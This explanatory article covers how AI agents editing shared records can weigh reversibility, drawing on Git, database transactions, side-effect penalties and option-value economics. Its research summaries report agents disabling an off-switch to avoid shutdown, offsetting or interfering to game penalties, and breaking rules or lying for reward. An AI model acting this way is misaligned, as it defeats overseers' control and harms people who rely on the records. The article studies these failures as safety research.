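# How an AI agent with edit rights on shared records should weigh reversibility

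## Shared records, edits and what it means to undo one

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions through tools. It runs commands, sends queries and edits files, and it reads the results before choosing the next step. It often works on shared records, which are stores of information that several people or systems read, change or rely on. A wiki, such as Wikipedia, is a website whose readers can edit its pages. A codebase is the source code of a program, which a team of developers works on together. A database holds structured entries, such as customers or stock levels, that other programs constantly look up. A registry is a list that others treat as authoritative, such as a list of who owns land, which companies exist or which doctors may practise.

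Edit rights allow different things in different kinds of shared record. On a wiki, an agent can rewrite or blank a page but usually can't delete it. In a codebase, it can add changes and, if its rights are broad enough, replace the team's history with its own. In a database, it can alter a single row or every row in a table with one command. In a registry, it may amend a fact that a bank or court then acts on.

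Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an edit. It affects whether an agent should make the edit, ask a person first, or leave the record alone. It seems reasonable to act if anyone can undo a mistake in a minute, and to ask first if nobody can. How far that rule of thumb holds depends on what undoing an edit involves, which varies with how the record stores its history.

### How records keep or lose their past

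A wiki stores every saved version of a page in its page history. An edit adds a new version without removing earlier ones, so an editor can open an old version and save it again. An edit that cancels an earlier one is called a revert, and normally both stay in the history. Wikipedia's help page on reverting describes an "undo" link and a faster tool, rollback, which lets administrators and approved editors cancel all of the last editor's consecutive edits without going through a confirmation page. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, however, deleting a page removes all its versions from public view, and only administrators can delete a page, view a deleted one or restore it.

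Most codebases are kept in Git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. A developer or an agent edits the files in a working directory and then makes a commit, which saves them as a permanent snapshot. A Git revert is similar to a wiki's. According to the Git manual, it records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, and the faulty commit stays where it was. A hard reset is more drastic because it moves a branch (a named line of commits) back to an older commit and overwrites the working files to match. *Reset Demystified*, a Git handbook chapter on the command, describes this as one of the very few cases in which Git destroys data, because the overwritten changes cannot be recovered if nobody had committed them.

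The abandoned commits survive for a while, and a developer can usually find them through the reflog, a local log of where the branch pointed before. Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days by default, but it sets a separate limit for entries the branch no longer reaches, which are the ones a hard reset leaves behind. *Git* (2024), a developer's guide to the command, gives this limit as 30 days. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains that routine clean-up eventually discards stored material that no commit leads to, once it is a few months old.

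All of this happens on one machine until a push sends the commits to the copy that the team shares. Git ordinarily refuses a push that would drop commits already there, but a forced push overrides the refusal. In the Git manual's example, a colleague has meanwhile built on the old history, and the forced push loses her work. A safer variant, force-with-lease, fails if somebody has moved the shared branch from where the sender expects it to be.

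Databases group changes into transactions. *Transactions*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob, which requires updating both customers' balances and the totals of their two branches. Until the program issues the COMMIT command, other users see none of these four updates, and the ROLLBACK command cancels them all. After COMMIT, all four become visible together and ROLLBACK can no longer cancel them. An agent can commit a change without realizing it, because PostgreSQL treats a statement sent on its own as a complete transaction and commits it at once. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the same behavior when they tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small database engine. The update was committed before the tool returned its answer, so there was no open transaction for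 the later ROLLBACK to cancel.

Undoing a change after it has been committed means restoring from backups. PostgreSQL logs every change to its data, and an administrator who has a full copy of the files and an unbroken series of logs since then can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes someone who drops a critical table at 5:15 on Tuesday evening and notices at noon on Wednesday. The administrator stops the server and restores the state of 5:14. This method can only restore the entire cluster, meaning every database on the server, so everyone's work since Tuesday evening is lost too. To avoid that, the administrator has to rebuild the old state on a second machine and copy the one table across.

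Many registries instead correct an error by adding a new entry that gives the right fact, with its own date and a reference to the old entry. They keep the old entry because others may have relied on it, and overwriting it would destroy the evidence of what they relied on. Bookkeepers do much the same when they cancel a wrong posting with an opposite one. The register is then correct and the error is still legible, but the register has not, strictly speaking, returned to its earlier state.

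### Restoration, compensation and deletion

Restoration returns a record exactly to its earlier state, as when an agent changes a telephone number, then finds the old number in a log and writes it back. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an edit without restoring the earlier state exactly. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money, but the accounts now show two payments where there had been none. Compensation is an old idea in database research, and Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply it to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. Their examples are sending a correction after an email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. They argue that the burden of compensating comes from the tools and not from the agent's skill, because better planning cannot unsend an email.

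Compensation is easy to mistake for restoration. Waghmare and Sufi, like Zhai and colleagues, sort actions into formal classes of reversibility. They had a tool create a table in SQLite and then deleted the table. Deleting an ordinary table returned the database to its earlier state, but deleting one with automatic row numbering left an empty internal table behind. The leftover table is harmless, but a program that compared the database before and after would find a difference.

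Soft deletion hides an entry or marks it as deleted while keeping its contents for later recovery, as Wikipedia does with a deleted article. Permanent deletion removes an entry so that the system keeps no recoverable copy. A Git user can permanently delete a file from one copy of a codebase by removing it from every past commit, clearing the logs that still point to it and running the "prune" command.

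A soft deletion can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has a standard notice telling administrators that the archive of deleted pages "may be periodically cleaned out", as shown on KDE's *MediaWiki:Undeletepagetext* page. On Wikipedia itself, administrators cannot restore pages deleted before a database crash on 8 June 2004, because the archive had no backup, according to Wikipedia's *Deletion review/Archive*.

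### The duplicate suppliers

Suppose a company keeps its suppliers in one shared database. Each entry holds a name, address, tax number and bank account. Buyers look suppliers up there before ordering, and the payment system copies the bank details every night. Over the years, staff have entered some suppliers twice. A matching program has listed 1,000 suspected duplicates, and a manager asks an agent to clear them. The agent can edit, hide and delete entries. Most of the suspected duplicates are presumably real, but some are two branches of a firm with separate bank accounts, or two unrelated firms with nearly the same name.

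Suppose that on Monday the agent deletes a supplier's entry after mistaking it for a duplicate. Overnight, the deletion spreads to the copies and systems that the record feeds, and the payment system drops the supplier's bank account. The deletion also affects what people do. On Tuesday, a clerk who cannot find the supplier sets an invoice aside, and a buyer places an order elsewhere. On Thursday, someone notices the mistake and restores the entry. The database looks just as it did on Monday morning, but the payment system may need a separate repair, the invoice is late, and a competitor has the order. The damage that a wrong edit does before it is corrected is called the harm before repair, and an undo command cannot reverse it.

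Large databases run with replicas, live duplicates that take over when a machine fails, but these are a poor safeguard against this kind of error because they repeat an accidental deletion as promptly as any other change. The documentation of Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, lists replicas as protection against broken hardware but not against wrong edits, for which it recommends backups or a replica that deliberately runs behind. In Git, every clone, a full copy of the codebase on someone's machine, holds the project's entire history, so commits that a forced push threw away may be recoverable from a colleague's clone. Clones also make permanent deletion hard. A developer who rewrites the shared history to remove a file must ask all contributors to move their work onto the new version, and a password that was in the file is still on their machines.

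Effects on people are harder still to undo. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, distinguishes undoing a stored fact, undoing a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect already out in the world, such as a payment. It finds that the ability to undo outside effects is the rarest of the three. Waghmare and Sufi's definition of exact restoration requires that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Taken strictly, this would exclude nearly every edit to a busy public wiki. It seems more useful to reserve the word restoration for the record and count the consequences separately, because they vary so much in size. Forty people may read a misspelt street name without harm, while one clerk who acts on a record with a missing bank account can lose the company a supplier.

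### What an undo depends on

Undoing an edit to the record itself requires that the earlier state was saved in full. That state can be lost even when the agent deletes nothing. For example, if the agent merges two supplier entries by writing one address over the other, and the database keeps no history, the old address is lost.

Undoing an edit also requires someone with the authority to restore the saved state. An agent may have the right to delete suppliers while only a database administrator can access the backups. The agent can't reverse such a deletion itself, so a plan that relies on undoing mistakes depends on calling the administrator. Waghmare and Sufi make a related point about audit logs, which record who changed what: a log may contain the whole earlier state, and the agent may still have no power to restore it.

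There may also be a time limit on undoing an edit, which matters if people are slow to notice the mistake. If the company permanently deletes hidden entries after 30 days and a supplier sends invoices once a quarter, people may not notice that the supplier's entry was wrongly deleted until its contents are gone.

Undoing an edit can also destroy work that others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file in which an agent edited one paragraph and a person then edited another. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the person's edit in all four variants of the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's change and kept the person's. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted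 a row that someone had since added to it. By the usual test this undo was perfect, because the database matched its original state. The researchers used small invented files and tables and made the edits one after another, so their results don't establish how often undoing destroys later work.

The supplier database would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Restoring Monday's backup on Thursday would bring back the wrongly deleted suppliers but also wipe out three days of new entries and updates to bank accounts. Restoring entry by entry avoids that, but someone must then find out which of the 1,000 deletions were wrong.

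An agent's task also tends to spread over several systems. A database can undo its own writes, but not the changes the agent made to a file or web service during the same task. Undoing one agent's work must also leave other agents' work intact. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes bringing the guarantees of databases to groups of agents. A coordinating program would label every action with the task it belongs to. It could then reverse a whole task, using saved versions where a system keeps them and compensating actions where it does not.

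The agent with the supplier list can hide all 1,000 entries and keep their contents, delete them permanently, try a small batch and wait for complaints, or ask the manager about the doubtful cases. The best choice depends on how many of the 1,000 are not duplicates, how long a wrong deletion goes unnoticed, how much harm each day without the entry does, and how much of the manager's time the questions would take.

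## Penalties for side effects and lost options

If the manager scores the agent only on how many of the 1,000 suspected duplicates it clears, hiding an entry earns the same score as permanently deleting it, so the agent has no reason to prefer hiding, which someone can undo. Researchers encountered this problem well before agents had edit rights on company databases. One of their main remedies is an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward when it changes what can still be reached or achieved.

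### Why a reward for the task is not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts its behavior to raise the total. The designer writes the reward with the task in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that such a reward "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The agent will then cause side effects, changes that its task did not call for, whenever they save it a step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus without needlessly deleting files.

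Agents built on language models show the same indifference. *RLVP* (2026) describes training them on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that don't affect the outcome, such as reading something before changing it. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When each violation was penalized, violations fell close to zero and the agents still succeeded at a high rate.

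A short list of rules can therefore work if a program can check them, but nobody can write a complete list. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action should leave unchanged. A list for the supplier database might forbid dropping tables and deleting suppliers with open invoices, but not merging two branches that have separate bank accounts. An impact penalty replaces the list with a general measure of change. The assumption is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unrequested change is more likely to hurt than to help. That seems fair for a database that staff use every day, although the database also contains the errors the agent is there to fix.

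### Relative reachability

The simplest impact penalty applies when the agent can no longer return to its starting state. It breaks down when the task itself requires something irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette: once the agent breaks an egg, it loses the whole reward for reversibility, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. Similarly, an agent that must email suppliers could not return to its starting state after sending the email, so it would incur no further penalty for deleting records.

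Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much the agent has lost. A state is one complete arrangement of the agent's world, such as the full contents of a database. The reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any way of acting can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number up to 1. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state 100 steps away scores 0.37, and an unreachable state scores 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

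penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x. Each term measures how much reachability the agent has lost for that state, and the "max" keeps gains from cancelling losses. When γ = 1, only states that have become unreachable count, so an action the agent can fully reverse incurs no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of it, but a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Agents with the simple reversibility penalty took the short route and pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the longer route and left the box movable.

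### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, though nobody cares about most of the states a database could be in. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure instead how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

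R(s, a) − (λ / SCALE(s)) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the agent uses only for measurement and does not pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) measures how much the action changes the agent's prospects for that goal. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss. SCALE(s) is normally the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward.

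The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes get the reward wrong and correct it later, but the correction won't help if the agent has already destroyed something required for the correct goal. They point out that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. If an action that hinders one goal usually hinders many others, a few random goals can substitute for the correct one, which nobody has written down.

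Suppose an agent can clear an entry from the supplier database, and there are three auxiliary goals: paying the supplier's next invoice, looking up its tax number, and exporting a list of active suppliers. Each goal is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, so SCALE is 30. If the agent hides the entry, it must unhide it before paying or looking anything up, and must filter it out of the export. Each value falls to 9, so the penalty is 3/30, or 0.10. If the agent permanently deletes the entry, payment and lookup become impossible and the export is unaffected. The values are then 0, 0 and 10, so the penalty is 20/30, or 0.67. With a task reward of 0.5 for clearing the entry and λ at 1, the total is 0.40 for hiding the entry, −0.17 for permanently deleting it, and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent hides it.

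This result depends on λ and on the choice of auxiliary goals. When λ is below 0.75, permanent deletion scores higher than doing nothing, so an agent without a command for hiding entries would choose deletion. When λ is above 5, the penalty for even hiding an entry exceeds the reward, and the agent leaves the list alone. If the export were the only auxiliary goal, permanent deletion would carry no penalty and would score higher than hiding.

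### What to compare an action with

Both methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices creates a different bad incentive.

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. It penalizes the agent for everything that has changed since, whoever changed it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the plate off the belt, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility. Researchers call this interference. In the supplier database, such an agent could reduce its penalty by blocking a colleague's legitimate deletion.

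The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. A colleague's deletion happens in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But the effects of the task itself count against the agent for as long as they last. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to its destruction. With this baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, a behavior called offsetting. A database agent might similarly merge two duplicate records, collect its reward and split them again.

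The stepwise inaction baseline, which the formula above uses, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, after everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized for an action once and gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent takes the action and then stops, and compares that with what follows if it does nothing.

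Even with rollouts, a penalty can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, an agent might pause the nightly copy to the payment system before a bulk edit and then have no incentive to restart it.

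Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring inaction from the start of the task. To discourage offsetting, they propose rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that the agent would collect more reward by avoiding shutdown. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task, protecting the effects that follow from the goal, and letting the agent undo the rest. In the supplier task, the agent would leave the entries merged and turn the nightly copy back on. However, someone would have to draw the graph, and Lindner and colleagues do not solve the problem for tasks without a distinct goal state.

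Doing nothing may also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, and an agent that stops after taking money from one account but before crediting the other creates a similar risk. Reading can also have consequences. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in settings where reading an item can prevent a change they need to make later, and they can't undo the reading within the episode.

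### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these design choices in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it faces shutdown unless it disables an off-switch. Offset has the vase on the belt, and in Interference the agent can stop a pallet on its way to someone. The agents used 30 random auxiliary goals, and most used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead.

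| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No model for looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
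| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The Correction results show why the method penalizes gains in ability. An agent that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch leaves it able to achieve more than doing nothing would. A penalty for losses alone does not count this gain. The version without a model failed because it compared only one step ahead. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, then at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, and the difference of 1 is too small to deter it.

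Relative reachability did worse than the full method, but Turner and colleagues ran it with an inaction baseline and a penalty for losses only. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own baseline and penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states. It also supports using random goals, since five were enough to prevent the side effect.

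The gridworlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how far green patterns, which the reward ignored, ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

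On the easiest building task, the agent with the penalty caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. With more green cells on the board, the figure was 63%, and the agent with the penalty earned less reward. On a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. On a building task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many side effects as the other agent and earned 111% as much reward.

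Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of the three tasks without random cells, though it received less reward. On the task with random cells, it usually received no reward. Penalizing a database agent for each field it changes would probably have similar results, working tolerably on a record that nobody else edits and badly on one that others edit often.

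The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### From game worlds to language models

The agents in these experiments learned one small game from scratch over thousands or millions of steps. An agent with edit rights today usually starts from a language model and can't practise on the live database. The experiments are therefore dated, but the idea of penalising side effects and lost options is still relevant.

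Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only later. Until then, the agent does best by maintaining its expected performance across a range of plausible goals. The supplier task fits this game fairly well, since the manager may not explain until Wednesday that branches of the same firm should stay separate.

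Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the formula to language models. A main model scores several possible actions for usefulness. Other models, the overseers, score the same actions on matters such as harm or honesty, and these scores replace the Q-values. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. Nobody has to choose λ in advance, because the system updates it after every action:

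new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless action. α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. If η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, the main model committed violations at a rate of 21.5% without oversight. With target rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the actual rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The average game reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5 under the strictest target and was 55.5 under the loosest. The method also kept violations near their targets in a coding test where weaker models reviewed a stronger one's work.

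The guarantee covers a long-run rate, so one permanent deletion of the whole supplier table would barely change it. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The guarantee also weakens when losses in shared records are discovered late. If discovery takes up to D actions, the guaranteed ceiling on the violation rate rises by D divided by the number of actions so far. For a job of 1,000 deletions, with losses discovered up to 200 deletions late, the ceiling rises by 20 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it would make a 5% target nearly meaningless for a job of this size.

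### Applying the penalty to a shared record

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a database in which each of 1,000 entries is either present or absent has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the exact method was intractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states. Their 2020 method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, also scaled poorly, and the exact calculation ran out of memory on a board with three boxes. A neural-network approximation left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without that reward. Attainable utility preservation needs only a few Q-values, but somebody still has to train them. Overseers' scores avoid that work but rely on another model's judgment. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact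 agency*, a review of the field, that all such estimates depend on the agent's imperfect model of the world.

A less demanding substitute is to learn which actions are reversible. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the agent to its starting conditions, and the agent avoided actions after which a return seemed too unlikely. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) used the order of events, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes their estimator as predicting whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the change back. For example, glasses often break but never become whole again. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this approach for judging reversibility within a fixed window of time and applying one threshold to every situation. Edit histories would probably also cause errors. Editors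 seldom restore deleted entries because most deletions are correct, so an estimator that learns from frequency could classify these deletions as hard to reverse. Developers can also score each tool's reversibility by hand.

A more basic problem is that the penalty measures the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. If an agent copies a supplier's details to a private file before deleting the entry, it can still pay the invoice and look up the tax number. Its penalty is therefore small, even though the clerk and the buyer have lost those details.

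For a similar reason, the penalty barely reflects harm that occurs before a repair. Turner and colleagues proved in their SafeLife paper that two states have similar values for every goal if the agent can move quickly between them. Suppose the agent can hide or restore an entry in one step, the reward for each goal is at most 1 per step, and the discount factor is again 0.996. Hiding the entry then changes the value of any goal by at most 1, out of a maximum of 250. This limit is the same whether the agent restores the entry immediately or on Thursday.

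Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, answer this by putting other people into the reward. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, V(s′) is how well someone else could do from there, and P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes what that person values. The "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set the balance between the agent and everyone else. One variant penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. Another counts effects on others while the agent is still working, such as when it carries a shared tool around all day after it no longer needs the tool. That variant comes closest to counting the harm done before a repair. All of them require an estimate of what others need from the record. A company could probably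 supply one for its clerks, buyers and payment system, but the readers of a public wiki are mostly unknown.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers penalized language-model agents for granting one another favors that harmed an absent team. Among favors designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less. Automatic checks that reported downstream errors seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

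Many small edits can also add up to a large loss when the penalty for each is too small to prevent it. Suppose each edit lowers every auxiliary value by 1%. Under the stepwise baseline, SCALE shrinks along with the values, so each edit carries the same penalty of 0.01. An agent that earns 0.5 per edit will make them all, and after 500 edits less than 1% of the original value is left. Measuring inaction from the start would capture the total loss. So would a penalty by Griffin and colleagues (2022), reviewed by Naiff and Goel, which ends up depending only on how the final state compares with the baseline. Both bring back some incentive to offset. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting may be acceptable and even useful, but warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm once people have made decisions based on them.

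The penalty also discourages good edits. If an agent fills in a supplier's missing bank account, the value of paying that supplier might rise from 0 to 10, and the agent would receive the same penalty as for making the payment impossible. Penalizing only losses would fix this but bring back the off-switch problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already pointed out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify which effects are bad, which is part of the work the penalty was meant to save.

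The cautious way to choose λ is to start high, where the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does the job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow and that lowering λ by a fixed step can take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing harm. The range in the supplier example, 0.75 to 5, is wide only because the numbers are invented. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high, which helps only if an answer is worth the designer's time.

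## Deciding when to act, wait or ask

When a manager checks the supplier list before the agent deletes anything, the check provides information but takes working hours and delays the deletion. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the value of such information when nobody can undo the choice that follows. Their first examples were forests and roads, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that can delete an entry now, wait, or ask.

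### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authorities do not yet know how much the forest will be worth to future visitors. They can keep it now and log it later, but they cannot undo the logging. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, summarizes Arrow and Fisher's proposal as reducing the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect the options it removes.

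Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and pick the plan with the best total. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the planners are indifferent to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. B₁ is the benefit in the first period. B₂, the benefit in the second, depends on an unknown quantity θ (theta), which the planner learns between the periods.

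value of keeping the forest = B₁(keep) + E[max{B₂(keep, θ), B₂(log, θ)}]

value of logging it = B₁(log) + E[B₂(log, θ)]

E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. In the first line, the "max" is inside the average because the planner picks the better use after learning θ. A planner who ignores the coming information would average each use first, then pick the one with the higher average. That can never give a better result, and the shortfall is the option value.

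Suppose removing a true duplicate saves the company $150 in confusion and double payments, permanently deleting a real supplier by mistake costs $5,000, and 2% of the entries on the list are real suppliers. Deletion gains an average of 0.98 × $150 − 0.02 × $5,000 = $47 per entry, so an agent that looks only at averages deletes everything. An agent that could first learn which entries are duplicates would delete only those and gain an average of $147 per entry, so the option value is the difference, $100 per entry.

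### When waiting pays

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business. In the model that Fisher takes from the book, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever, and the price of widgets rises or falls once, after the first period. Suppose the factory costs $1,600, a widget sells for $200 this year and for either $300 or $100 every year after that, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now yields an average profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the average profit is worth $773 today. Waiting is better, even though building now is also profitable on average. McDonald and Siegel found in simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

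Waiting can also be worse than acting now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns 4 or 0 with equal chances. Starting now yields 1 on average. Waiting to learn the outcome yields 1.5 on average, but a period later, so it is better only if a dollar next period is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today. Traeger divides the value of waiting into what the planner gains by learning and what the project would be worth later if the planner learned nothing. It is better to start now when the average net benefit of doing so exceeds their sum.

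Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work for an option value to exist. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. For an agent with edit rights, the condition about time is the easiest to overlook. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

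The information must also be able to change the choice. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows this with a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways now and how much to pave later. Future news affects how much the planner should pave today only if some possible news would make the planner regret that paving and other possible news would not.

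An agent that leaves a doubtful supplier entry alone for a week will probably know no more about it afterwards. It will learn more by hiding the entry and waiting, because a clerk who needs the supplier will complain. Asking the manager is faster, if the manager knows the supplier or is willing to look it up.

### A rule for prior review

Prior review, a human check before an edit takes effect, costs money and misses some mistakes. Let p be the chance that the edit is wrong, q the share of wrong edits that the reviewer catches, L the loss from a wrong edit, c the cost of the review and d the cost of the delay. Without review, the average loss is p × L. With review, the mistakes that slip through cost (1 − q) × p × L, and the company also pays c + d. Review is therefore cheaper when

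q × p × L > c + d

In the supplier example, p is 0.02. Suppose the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten and spends $4 worth of time on each entry. The duplicates have sat in the database for years, so d is 0. For permanent deletion, with L at $5,000, review is worth 0.9 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $90 per entry, far more than the $4 it costs. The $90 is the option value of $100 minus 10% for the mistakes the reviewer misses.

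For an edit that someone can undo, L is the cost of the repair plus the harm done before the repair. If restoring a hidden entry costs $10, each day without the entry costs $20, and someone notices after two days, L is $50. Review is then worth $0.90 per entry, and the agent should go ahead without review.

Even a reversible edit can need review. Review starts to pay when L reaches about $222 ($4 divided by 0.018). If nobody notices a mistakenly hidden entry for 11 days, L is $230. If the supplier delivers a part that keeps a production line running, L could pass $222 within the hour.

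For the whole list of 1,000 entries, the averages are:

| Course | Wrong edits that take effect | Loss from them | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently, no review | 20 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Delete permanently after review | 2 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Hide, no review | 20 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Hide after review | 2 | $100 | $4,000 | $4,100 |

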